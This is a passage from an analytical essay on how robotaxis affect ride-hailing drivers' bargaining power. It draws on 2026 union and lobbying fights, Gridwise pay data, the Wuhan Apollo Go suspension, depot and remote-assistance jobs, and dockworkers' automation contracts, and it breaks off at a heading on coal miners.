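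An estimated 800,000 drivers can now bargain under the California law, according to *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026), a June report from the organizing drive. One of them, Margarita Penalosa, said she had made $30 an hour after expenses eight years earlier and now made $6 to $10, sometimes driving 14 hours a day. It is too early to know whether a union can raise her pay.

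Neither law came from a strike that cut off rides. But the drivers had help from large unions such as the Service Employees International Union, whose members include janitors, security guards and hospital workers. Employers still need those workers, so even a political victory for drivers may depend partly on the demand for other people's labor.

Workers have a formal say at the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, whether or not their labor is needed. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the agency's annual conference. In June 2025 the conference decided to aim for a binding convention on platform work and left the final negotiation to its 2026 session. Workers can therefore influence the text without striking, but governments hold half the votes, and a convention binds only the countries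 that ratify it.

### Keeping robotaxis out

A union contract does little for a driver who loses her passengers to robotaxis. In 2026, drivers and their allies in several states campaigned to keep robotaxis out or limit their numbers.

Their clearest success was in Massachusetts. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, met labor leaders in April and May to discuss a proposal to let companies such as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operate there. The labor leaders objected that it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transportation (Bennett, 2026, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*). Governor Healey's administration left the proposal out of its economic development bill, and neither chamber of the legislature added it.

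Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives the App Drivers Union much of the credit for the state's decision. The headline credits only drivers, but the story describes meetings with leaders from several labor groups. The drivers' union was not certified by the state until late May, so established unions probably did much of the lobbying. The story reports no strike threats. Wilkins quotes Mark Fagan, a transportation consultant who teaches at Harvard, who suggests the governor's office might have listened because unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc."

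Waymo could still return to the legislature, and Healey has not ruled out a future bill. In *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, Petersen (2026) reported from Cambridge that drivers' unions rallied against the company again in October.

Early in the 2026 legislative session, New York Governor Kathy Hochul abandoned her push to admit Waymo. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) compares this with Uber's campaign to change car insurance law, which mostly succeeded. Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of the year. Uber and a group it funds spent about $13.8 million, mainly on the insurance campaign, and the group's political committee spent almost $12 million more supporting Hochul's primary campaign. Lawmakers passed two of the three insurance changes Hochul had proposed.

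Jefferson suggests that the difference in spending explains the difference in results. Spending may well have helped, since the New York State Trial Lawyers Association, which Hochul cast as her adversary on insurance, spent only $715,000. But the two contests were over different questions, and Waymo had less money spent on its behalf and also faced opposition from unions.

An Illinois bill for a robotaxi pilot program had stalled by mid-November while drivers warned about job losses, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated* (Malevska, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers could take the bill up again. Robotaxi legislation had stalled in at least eight states by May, including Oregon, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). In September, Oregon's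 drivers' union was collecting supporters for a campaign called "Drivers Say Waymo Hell No".

Drivers in Georgia have a harder task than those in Boston, who only needed lawmakers to do nothing. *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reported that drivers rallied in an Atlanta park on July 9 and circulated a petition calling for the regulation of Waymo's cars. But Georgia has allowed driverless cars since 2017, and Waymo was already carrying passengers in Atlanta, so the drivers need lawmakers to pass a restriction.

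This difference makes the successes look more impressive than they are. A bill can fail because of a crowded calendar, a nervous committee chair or an unrelated dispute, and opponents often need to persuade only a few people to stop it. Driverless cars are already legal in about half the country, and there is no evidence so far that drivers could get them removed. A company can also bring a failed bill back every year, and once its cars are running, passengers who like them have a reason to defend the service.

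Washington, D.C., may offer drivers something in return for admitting robotaxis. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill that council member Charles Allen revised in November after a ten-hour hearing in July. The bill would give ride-hailing drivers the right to organize and bargain collectively. Each robotaxi company could have at most 200 cars and the whole city at most 800, a limit the council could raise only by passing another law.

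Uber estimates that one driverless car in California does the work of about four drivers, most of whom work part-time. If the same ratio held in Washington, 800 cars would replace the work of about 3,200 drivers. The bill would charge companies 7.5 cents a mile, half the original rate, and for the first three years some of the money would go toward retraining displaced drivers. If each of the 800 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fee would raise $3 million a year. At most a quarter of that, $750,000, would be available for retraining, or about $230 a year for each of the 3,200 drivers.

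The cap would therefore protect drivers much more than the retraining money would. But the council had not passed the bill by early November, and Rogers thinks paid service is unlikely to start before 2028 even if it passes this year.

### Why Uber sided with the unions

Some of the pressure to slow robotaxis now comes from Uber, which spent years fighting unions and once planned to build the cars itself. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora Innovation in 2020 for about $4 billion, little more than half its valuation a year earlier. Drawing on Financial Times reporting, Sellers (2026) writes in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* that Uber has since put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in other companies' driverless technology.

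Uber can accept robotaxis as long as customers book them through Uber. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast that he wanted "every safe robot driver on the platform", as quoted in Jewish World Review. But Waymo owns its technology and can sell rides through its own app, and Uber earns nothing from trips if passengers switch to that app. Waymo's cars had been available through Uber in Phoenix since 2023, but that partnership ended the same month, according to Ride AI, an industry newsletter.

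Uber also began a new policy campaign that month. Harry Hartfield, who directs its policy on driverless cars and AI, told Axios that the company would not get such cars into Chicago, Boston or New York unless it dealt with the difficult issues, including jobs. Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) acknowledges that driverless cars could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", and that new jobs in maintenance and remote operations are unlikely to absorb most of the drivers who lose work.

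Uber's answer is a mixed fleet, which it calls a hybrid network. Its paper makes a reasonable case for one, though each argument also favors a company that already has drivers. Some passengers need a person to help them into the car, and driverless services may have to shut down without warning in bad weather or a blackout. Drivers can come online for a concert and go home afterward, whereas a company with only robotaxis would need enough cars for its busiest hour and leave many idle at other times. Uber also says that about 8,000 of the American cities it serves probably won't be workable for driverless cars in the foreseeable future.

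In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed a law requiring human drivers to provide at least 85 percent of a robotaxi operator's rides during a three-year pilot. Wired obtained the draft through public records, according to Popa's *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (2026). New Jersey lawmakers were also considering requiring robotaxis to have cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). The requirement would shut out Tesla, whose robotaxis use only cameras. In Washington, Uber opposed a bill that would let robotaxis run without a safety driver.

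Waymo replied that the rule was unnecessary because its cars already operate alongside human-driven services in several cities. That addresses the concern that passengers would have no human driver to call. It is less reassuring for drivers, who could lose most of their trips to Waymo even if the apps they work through kept operating.

By September Uber had joined unions in pressing for limits. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, acknowledged how strange this looked. Manny Pastreich, president of 32BJ SEIU, a service workers' union based in New York, told the Financial Times that Uber and labor had occasionally been on the same side and that their pressure had helped delay the next stages of the rollout. But Sellers reports that Pastreich's union isn't counting on Uber's support to last. A former Uber executive told the newspaper, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." (AVs are autonomous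 vehicles.)

### What an 85 percent rule would do

Suppose an operator provides 10,000 rides a day in New Jersey. Under Uber's proposal, robotaxis could supply at most 1,500 of them, and the operator would need drivers for the other 8,500. Waymo would have to recruit those drivers or put its cars on a platform that already had them. Uber could comply without changing anything, because robotaxis make up less than 0.5 percent of its trips companywide. That share could grow thirtyfold before it reached the 15 percent cap.

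The rule could also restore some of the leverage that drivers lose to robotaxis. If half the drivers went on strike, the rest would provide only 4,250 rides. An operator that had to meet the 85 percent requirement every day could then run only 750 robotaxi rides, for a total of 5,000. The strike would cut service by half, as it would in a city with no robotaxis.

But if the state checked the requirement only once a year, the operator could keep all its robotaxis running during a short strike and make up the human rides later, and drivers would lose much of the benefit. A union therefore has reason to care about the period over which the state calculates the percentage, as well as the percentage.

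A quota of this kind makes drivers necessary by law even where machines could do the work. It resembles Korinek and Suh's idea of reserving some jobs for people, but the New Jersey quota would cover only a three-year pilot. That protection would be much less durable than the one the platforms secured for Proposition 22, which takes a seven-eighths legislative majority to amend. Drivers in New Jersey would need to renew their quota just as robotaxis became more capable.

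### How long Uber's reason could last

Uber has a reason to protect drivers from Waymo because it needs them and Waymo does not. If passengers could get a cheap robotaxi anywhere tomorrow, Waymo could take Uber's customers before Uber had enough cars of its own. Slowing the spread of robotaxis gives Uber's partners time to catch up. In *Uber's About-Face*, Steinhorn (2026), who used to work for Uber, thinks the campaign's purpose is to buy that time.

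That reason would weaken if Uber's partners could supply enough robotaxis to replace its drivers, or if Waymo agreed to put its cars back on Uber's app. It could weaken sooner if Waymo kept expanding despite the campaign. Uber might then decide that its best chance was to automate as fast as possible, and a rule protecting drivers would slow it down.

The change is likely to come city by city. Broderick (2026) reported on December 2, in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, that Uber customers in Las Vegas could now ride in fully driverless cars from Motional, which Hyundai owns. Three months earlier, Uber had launched London's first commercial robotaxi service, ahead of Waymo. Uber can therefore argue for drivers in New Jersey while it replaces some of their work in Nevada. It will need drivers for longer in the 8,000 cities it considers unsuitable for driverless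 cars.

Even while Uber still needs drivers, it needs only enough of them to come online, and it wants to keep their pay down. In its policy paper, Uber warns that where drivers' benefits depend on fares, robotaxi companies may target the places where labor costs most. Ao and colleagues' model of minimum wages suggests that the concern is legitimate, but Uber could also use it to argue against a raise for drivers in Massachusetts.

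Unions can still use Uber's support to win things that might outlast it. Unlike a short pilot, a right to bargain or a cap that lawmakers must vote to raise would remain in force after Uber changed its mind. But if robotaxis took most of the work, the App Drivers Union would have fewer members to pay dues, attend rallies and vote as a bloc, and it might then depend entirely on its allies to keep the laws in place.

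### Whether companies that gain from replacement write the rules

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their money to shape policy in their favor. So far, Waymo's lobbying has had little success in Massachusetts or New York. That might seem to count against their claim, and it gives some support to Jedlička's criticism that they leave out organized resistance.

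But Waymo has spent little on lobbying by the standards of this industry. The $1.1 million it spent in New York is about half a percent of what the platforms spent on Proposition 22. It would be stronger evidence if robotaxi companies spent $200 million on a ballot campaign and lost. Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026) reports that Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June, over twice as much as a year earlier and close to what Uber spent.

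Proposition 22 also shows that companies can shape policy in their favor while they still need workers. The platforms already outspent the unions without robotaxis, and most of Uber's lobbying money in New York went toward insurance. Replacing workers could worsen the existing imbalance by giving companies larger profits to spend and workers less leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition accounts less well for the split between Uber and Waymo. Uber has fallen behind in replacing drivers and has responded partly by asking lawmakers to slow its rival. Competition can therefore give workers a powerful ally, at least for a while. If Uber's partners catch up, the two companies will have much less reason to oppose each other on this question, and they could lobby together for faster replacement.

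We would learn most from a state that kept its limits on robotaxis after Uber had stopped supporting them, because drivers' votes and union allies would then be the likelier reason the limits survived. If the limits disappeared soon after Uber withdrew its support, that would suggest they had depended on a company's need for drivers.

Congress could act before any state gets that far. In May, Axios reported that lawmakers might add rules for driverless cars to a highway funding bill that Congress had to pass, and that the Trump administration was trying to clear the way for cars without steering wheels or pedals. If a federal law overrode state limits, drivers would lose the benefit of being well organized in states like Massachusetts. They would have to win again in Congress, where they would also need votes from states whose drivers have no union.

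## What has happened to drivers where robotaxis operate

Drivers in Massachusetts and New York campaigned before robotaxis had arrived. In San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, drivers have worked alongside robotaxis for a year or more, so we can look for signs that platforms need drivers less and for any effect on drivers' pay. The evidence is thin, and most of the figures come from one company.

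### How many rides robotaxis provide

Waymo carries passengers in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as its next locations, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before.

More recent figures are available for California, where robotaxi companies report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record and 50 percent more than a year earlier. But July and August were weak, and ridership for the third quarter as a whole was 3 percent lower than in the second.

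Investors are still paying for much of this growth. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million from July to September and lost $2.05 billion. Some of that loss came from the division's other businesses. Waymo itself raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, so drivers are competing with a service that probably doesn't have to make a profit yet.

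China's largest robotaxi service is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. Baidu reported 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with more than 300,000 in the busiest week. In March 2026, a system failure stopped the service in Wuhan, its main market. Apollo Go had provided just over 20 million rides in total by February. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), published in August, gives a total of just over 23 million. The service therefore provided roughly three million rides over several months, fewer than in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

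Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, though it was only testing in some, such as London. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's results. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometers, in California alone.

Sellers puts robotaxis' share of Uber's trips at under 0.5 percent, but this is a companywide average and doesn't show their share in particular cities. If a city accounts for 1 percent of Uber's trips, robotaxis could provide a third of the Uber rides there and add only a third of a percentage point to the companywide figure. The figure also excludes rides booked through Waymo's own app.

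S&P Global, a financial data company, projects that driverless cars will provide about 10 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and match human drivers' share around 2041, according to Quartz. The timing could easily be wrong, but any similar forecast would put today's drivers near the beginning of the change.

### Two analyses that seem to disagree

Gridwise, a company that tracks what ride-hailing drivers earn, has published two comparisons of robotaxi cities with the country as a whole, and they leave opposite impressions. The first, described in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, covers July 2024 to July 2025. Hourly pay fell by 6.9 percent in San Francisco, 5.3 percent in Austin, 4.7 percent in Los Angeles and 3.8 percent in Phoenix, but rose by 1 percent nationally.

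The second comparison, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, adds Atlanta and runs from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. In this comparison, the platforms seem to have become more generous to drivers. Platform fee rates fell in all five cities, by 17.6 percent overall, but rose in the rest of the country. In San Francisco, the median fee rate fell from 19.0 to 10.2 percent, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter.

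Gridwise's figures for the end of 2025, which Quartz reported, fall between the two.

| Period | Measure | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | down 3.8% to 6.9% | up 1.0% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Trips per hour | down 5.3% | down 2.6% |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Platform fee rate | down 17.6% | up 6.9% |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Bonus pay per trip | up 186% | up 41% |

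Much of the disagreement arises because these are different measures. Suppose a driver completes two trips an hour and earns $12 for each, or $24 an hour. The platform then takes a smaller share, which raises her pay per trip by 5 percent to $12.60, but robotaxis take some of her passengers and she completes only 1.8 trips an hour. She now makes $22.68 an hour, which is 5.5 percent less. If she then drives 36 hours a week instead of 30, her quarterly earnings rise by about 13 percent, even though she still earns less per hour than before.

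In the year to the end of 2025, pay per trip rose in most of the robotaxi cities, but hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco because drivers completed fewer trips.

The first comparison would also have missed a rise in bonus and incentive pay if most of it came after July 2025. Over the two years, bonus pay per trip in the robotaxi cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43, while payments that Gridwise calls incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Together they rose from $0.91 to $1.61.

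The incentive figures are hard to reconcile, though. Incentives fell 47.1 percent nationwide over one year in the first comparison but rose nationwide over two years in the second. Either platforms reversed the cut in the second year or Gridwise sorted the payments differently. If Gridwise sorted them differently, we can't read the two analyses as a single series.

Both analyses also use data from drivers who track their earnings with Gridwise, and these drivers may drive more, or more carefully, than others. The analyses compare whole markets, so a local change in fuel prices, tourism or the number of drivers could produce the same pattern. Gridwise acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes.

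The fee rate fell by 46.3 percent in San Francisco but by only 3.3 percent in Los Angeles. State law can't explain that difference, because the same California rules on insurance and drivers' pay apply in both cities. It could reflect a heavier presence of robotaxis in San Francisco, but a comparison of only two cities can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

The first analysis also fits poorly with the simplest explanation for lower pay, that robotaxis take passengers and leave drivers waiting. The share of time drivers spent with passengers fell 8.6 percent in Los Angeles, but San Francisco's 3.1 percent fall was close to the national one, and the share rose slightly in Austin and Phoenix. Hourly pay fell in those two cities anyway, so something other than waiting must have lowered it.

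### Why platforms might be taking less

In San Francisco, the platform's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip over the two years, while the median price to passengers stayed at $16.95. That leaves up to $1.46 more per trip for drivers, although some of it could have gone to insurance and taxes.

Platforms may be paying drivers more so that fewer quit. The platform in Castro, Gao and Martin's simulation favors drivers for a time for the same reason. If drivers quit and service got worse, Uber and Lyft could lose passengers to Waymo. The rise in bonuses fits this explanation.

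Price competition could also lower the fee rate. Passengers who can use Waymo have less reason to accept a higher fare from Uber, which may be why San Francisco's median price didn't change in two years. Nationally, fares rose about 7.2 percent in roughly the period of the first analysis, according to The Rideshare Guy. But price competition doesn't explain why drivers would get the money. A platform under pressure might just as well pay them less and cut its prices. Competition better explains why the money came out of the platform's share, since passengers would not pay more.

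Atlanta does not fit this explanation well. Until January 2028, passengers there can book Waymo's cars only through Uber, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026), so the cars do not compete with Uber's app. Yet the fee rate fell by 28.7 percent in Atlanta, more than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Lyft may have cut its own share to keep drivers and passengers. But Waymo began service in Atlanta only in June 2025, about halfway through the two years, and I suspect that something besides robotaxis contributed to the drop.

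The higher quarterly earnings in San Francisco could also mean that some drivers have left. If five drivers earn $2,000 a quarter and five earn $8,000, the average is $5,000. If two of the low earners quit, the average for the other eight is $5,750, which is 15 percent higher even though none of them earns more than before.

If drivers were leaving quickly enough, those who stayed would have more trips each. This had not happened by the end of 2025, when trips per hour were still falling faster in the robotaxi cities than elsewhere, but it could have happened in the following months. Following the same drivers over time would settle the question, because their earnings would rise only if they were paid more or worked more.

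It seems most likely that platforms couldn't easily raise fares and paid more to keep drivers, while driver departures somewhat inflated the averages. If so, drivers gained because platforms with a rival still needed to keep them. That need may not last, so a low fee rate in 2026 is weak evidence that drivers have kept their leverage.

An independent study could do much better than these comparisons. Robotaxis usually serve only part of a metropolitan area, and the boundary moves when the company expands. A researcher with trip records could compare drivers who mostly work just inside the new boundary with those who work just outside it, before and after the expansion. Fuel prices and state laws would affect both groups alike. No such study seems to have been published yet.

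### What drivers in Atlanta and Austin report

Drivers' accounts are more pessimistic than Gridwise's figures. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union has told city officials that its members report lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Liza Ramsey, who speaks for the union, acknowledged that it has no hard data. It relies on complaints from drivers, who share screenshots of their earnings in a group chat. The union has an incentive to emphasize drivers' losses because it is campaigning for a fee on each robotaxi ride, and drivers who had a good week are probably less likely to post about it.

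Still, the union could be right even though Atlanta's fee rate fell from 18.4 to 13.1 percent. On a $20 fare, that change is worth $1.06. If all of it goes to a driver who used to receive $14, she now gets $15.06. Ten trips would bring her $150.60 instead of $140, but nine would bring only about $135.50. She earns less than before if she loses more than about 7 percent of her trips.

Experienced drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40 percent from the year before, and nearly all of them named Waymo's arrival as the turning point. Gridwise reported that hourly pay there fell by 5.3 percent. The drivers' earnings may have fallen more than hourly pay partly because drivers who no longer find the work worthwhile also drive less.

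But Waymo had only about 100 cars in Austin at the time. At Uber's ratio of about four mostly part-time drivers per car, they would have replaced the work of about 400 people. That would be 30 to 40 percent of all the driving only if Austin had 1,000 to 1,300 such drivers, which seems far too few for a city of about a million people. Drivers who worked the neighborhoods where the cars were concentrated may have had losses that large. Elsewhere, another cause is more likely, perhaps a growing number of drivers.

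The Rideshare Guy also polled its YouTube audience, and about a third of more than 1,000 respondents said they were worried about robotaxis. That is lower than I expected for a self-selected audience of drivers.

### When the robotaxis disappeared from Wuhan

Wuhan allows the opposite comparison, because it had a large robotaxi service and suddenly lost it. On the evening of March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on ring roads and other main roads. They had lost contact with the company's servers, and a safety rule made them halt where they were, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report. Several cars hit them from behind, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Apollo Go suspended its service citywide the next day.

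Riders began to get cars again in some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), though some who tried found that no car came. In November, local officials said the company was running road tests in one district to prepare for a return in stages, 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported.

*趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that before the failure, a ten-kilometer ride cost 4 to 16 yuan in a robotaxi and 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi. Baidu's chief executive said in 2025 that Apollo Go could charge that little in Wuhan and still cover each car's direct operating costs. If so, drivers there faced a rival that could keep fares low for longer than one that lost money on every ride, even if the business as a whole wasn't profitable.

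If robotaxis had been holding down drivers' pay in Wuhan, their pay should have risen in April compared with pay in similar Chinese cities that had never had many robotaxis. FintecDaily puts peak service at 20 rides per car per day, so every 1,000 cars in storage would have returned up to 20,000 rides a day to human drivers. Apollo Go does not publish the size of its fleet, so we don't know how many rides drivers actually regained. Any rise in pay might also have been brief, because many people in China are ready to drive for a platform, and newcomers would soon have taken some of the extra trips.

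I know of no published earnings data that would test this, only anecdotes. One driver told 王 that the roads ran more smoothly without the robotaxis. Many riders missed them and said they liked the price, the clean cars and the absence of drivers who refuse trips or ask for more money. A passenger who was trapped on the night of the failure, and got a half-price coupon as compensation, was less keen. 王's article is a commentary that relies on social media posts, so we can't tell how common these views were.

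A technical failure and the regulators' reaction to it took Wuhan's robotaxis off the road within a day and kept most of them off for months. The city's drivers didn't have to do anything to bring this about, but they had no way to make it last.

### The people who keep driverless cars running

Robotaxis still need a good deal of human work. Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student at George Washington University who studies the industry, lists jobs in remote operation, customer support, fleet maintenance and incident coordination in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025). A driver does most of this work herself, such as cleaning the seats and deciding what to do about a blocked street.

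Some former drivers now service robotaxi fleets. Lyft runs a depot for Waymo's cars in Nashville, where Chauncy Thompson inspects, cleans and charges them. He told Business Insider that he much prefers the job to driving, partly because the hours are regular (retold in Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). A colleague who had driven for Lyft for over a decade also liked the new job better, though he missed talking to passengers. Lyft chose which workers the reporter met.

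There are few such jobs. Waymo's largest depot, an 80,000-square-foot building in Nashville, employs only about 70 people full time. If it serviced 200 cars, each doing the work of four drivers, there would be one depot job for about every 11 drivers the cars replaced. With 400 cars, there would be one for about every 23. The depot jobs are full-time and most of the driving is part-time, so the loss in hours would be smaller than these ratios suggest.

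Remote assistance needs even fewer people for each ride. When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, it stops and someone helps it remotely. Hubbard counts 161,824 of these stops in California from July to September, which is about 4 for every 100 rides, or 73 an hour. If each took five minutes of one person's time, six people at a time would be enough on average, or 18 over three eight-hour shifts.

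Waymo provided about 44,000 rides a day in the state over those months. It would take nearly 2,800 drivers, each completing 16 trips a day, to provide as many. The company must employ many more than 18 remote assistants, since it has to cover busy hours, breaks and emergencies. But even 180 assistants would be one for every 15 drivers needed to provide the same rides.

Cars needed remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter, the same rate as in the second. They drove many more miles in the third quarter, and nearly half of those miles were empty, as cars waited for passengers, traveled to pick them up or perhaps prepared for new territory. Because cars drove more miles for each passenger, they needed help about 4 times per 100 rides, up from about 3.3.

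### Whether those workers could stop the service

If Waymo's remote assistants in California all stopped work at once, most passengers would notice nothing at first, because about 96 of every 100 rides involve no stop for help. But 73 cars would be stranded each hour, adding up to more than 360 after five hours, unless some continued unaided or other staff went out to move them. In Wuhan, 80 to 100 stationary cars jammed main roads and ended the service for months. Waymo would probably have to suspend rides long before it reached that point.

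So a few dozen people could do within hours what thousands of drivers have rarely managed with a log-off strike. It is less certain that they could win anything that way. They work through screens, and a company can send the same requests to an office in another city or country, or train its managers to answer them. The service needs these workers as a group, but the group is small enough for an employer to replace entirely.

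Safety rules may further weaken the position of remote staff. China has drafted a mandatory national standard under which driverless cars may use remote assistance but must not depend on it for the driving itself. If the connection fails, the car must stop safely on its own. This is a sensible response to what happened in Wuhan. It would also make a walkout by remote staff less dangerous and therefore easier for the company to withstand, although the stopped cars still wouldn't complete their trips.

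If depot workers stopped work, the effect would take longer to appear but might be harder to avoid. A car that nobody charges will be out of service within a day or so, and workers in another country can't plug it in. Depot workers also see one another every day, so they can agree on a strike much more easily than drivers who have never met. In these respects, the 70 people in Nashville are more like Borretti's dockworkers than like Uber drivers.

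The depot workers' weakness is that other people can learn their job quickly. Drivers already know how to clean a car and check its tires, and a city where robotaxis have taken much of the work will have plenty of drivers looking for other jobs. The company could hire them as permanent replacements during a strike over pay. Even if the depot workers won, the gains would go to only 70 people. They have no obligation to bargain for the drivers, and the two groups' interests conflict. Drivers would benefit from slowing the spread of robotaxis, while the depot workers want to keep the depot open.

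Delivery companies have begun to divide the work between couriers and driverless vans. Wuhan has 100 of these vans in regular use, and they have cut the cost of the last stage of delivery by a fifth, according to 新浪汽车's *武汉百台无人配送车常态化上岗，成本降两成但路权安全待考* (2026). The article is short and self-published, and it gives no basis for the estimate. Couriers still load each van, plan its route on a phone, and unlock and unload it when it arrives, but they make fewer trips back to the depot. A company therefore needs fewer couriers for the same number of parcels, though its deliveries would still stop if all of them refused to load the vans.

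## Other cases in which labor stopped being needed

No city has stopped needing its drivers yet. Dockworkers have already lost much of their work to containers and cranes, and coal miners have lost much of theirs to other fuels. Some governments have also relied for decades on income from oil, which takes few people to produce. These cases cover stages that gig work has not reached, although they all happened in a world that still needed human labor.

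### What dockworkers got for accepting machines

In the 1950s, American dockworkers still loaded most cargo one barrel, bale or crate at a time. Container shipping began in 1956, and the leaders of the two dockworkers' unions saw that it would eliminate jobs (Levinson 2012, *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*). The Atlantic coast union resisted, while Harry Bridges, who led the Pacific coast union, chose to bargain. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, explains that he and his colleagues thought they could delay new technology only temporarily before it led to a showdown. They preferred to sell their control over working methods while employers would still pay well for it.

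The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers relax many of the union rules that limited how much cargo went into each load and set how many men worked in each gang. Employers could also use labor-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. In return, they would add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of the money guaranteed dockworkers a minimum weekly income if the new methods reduced their hours. The rest paid for other benefits, including pensions for men who retired early.

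The guarantee covered only "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition". Someone who would have found work on the docks ten years later got nothing. It also did not apply when hours fell because trade was slow, and if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. The union also sold some of its freedom to strike, since employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the annual $5 million, if dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement.

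The agreement ran until July 1966. According to Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group that is hostile to the union's leaders, members had approved it by two to one but approved its successor by only about seven to five. The second agreement let employers choose some permanent employees themselves. A third led to a 134-day strike that began in 1971 and ended in defeat. Later contracts also allowed automation, as the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) pointed out in a letter about a Los Angeles terminal.

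The Atlantic union eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers. Levinson notes that a tax on containers was still funding the payments in New York in 2005, decades later. This is unusually good evidence that workers can keep a gain after employers stop needing them. But the displaced men belonged to a union whose other members still ran the port and could have closed it if the payments had stopped. Drivers who lose their work to robotaxis may have no such colleagues. The closest would be the depot workers, whose interests conflict with theirs.

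Containers also moved work to places where the union had no control, such as inland warehouses and offices with computers. In 2012 a few hundred clerks went on strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, partly over this kind of work. Thousands of dockworkers refused to cross their picket lines, and the dispute threatened about $1 billion of trade a day. The union had accepted unlimited machinery half a century earlier, but its remaining members could still threaten trade on that scale. This fits Borretti's suggestion that a small group can keep its leverage until machines replace the last of its members.

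### The East Coast strike of 2024

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63 (Fortune, 2025). None of the log-off strikes described earlier won anything comparable. A port can't find thousands of crane operators the same evening by offering a bonus, the way a delivery platform can find more couriers.

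Automation took longer to settle. In November the union declared an impasse over semi-automated equipment, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's president, Harold Daggett, and publicly sided with the dockworkers. The two sides reached a deal in January, a week before their deadline. A source told Fortune that the ports would get more freedom to introduce technology but would have to hire new workers when they did. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that the contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those with no human interaction, for its duration.

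The International Longshoremen's Association (2025), the dockworkers' union, described its new contract for East and Gulf Coast ports as providing "full protections against automation". That is too strong, because the contract allows some automation in exchange for job guarantees, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports and expires on September 30, 2030. The two sides will then have to bargain again, with better machines available.

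It is hard to say how much the dockworkers' ability to close the ports contributed to the automation deal. They had just closed them in a strike, and a second strike was possible in January, but the union also called Trump's support a major boost. The pay raise is clearer evidence of economic leverage, because employers offered it during the strike, before Trump intervened.

On the docks, unlike in most gig work, machines have already replaced much of the workforce, so we can see which promises were kept. But the dockworkers who remained after containers arrived still have bargaining power, because each now handles far more trade and their union can still organize a strike along a whole coast. Those who lost their jobs could look for other work in an economy that still needed human labor. Under full automation, workers would have neither that bargaining power nor other jobs to look for.

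### Coal miners and the switch to oil

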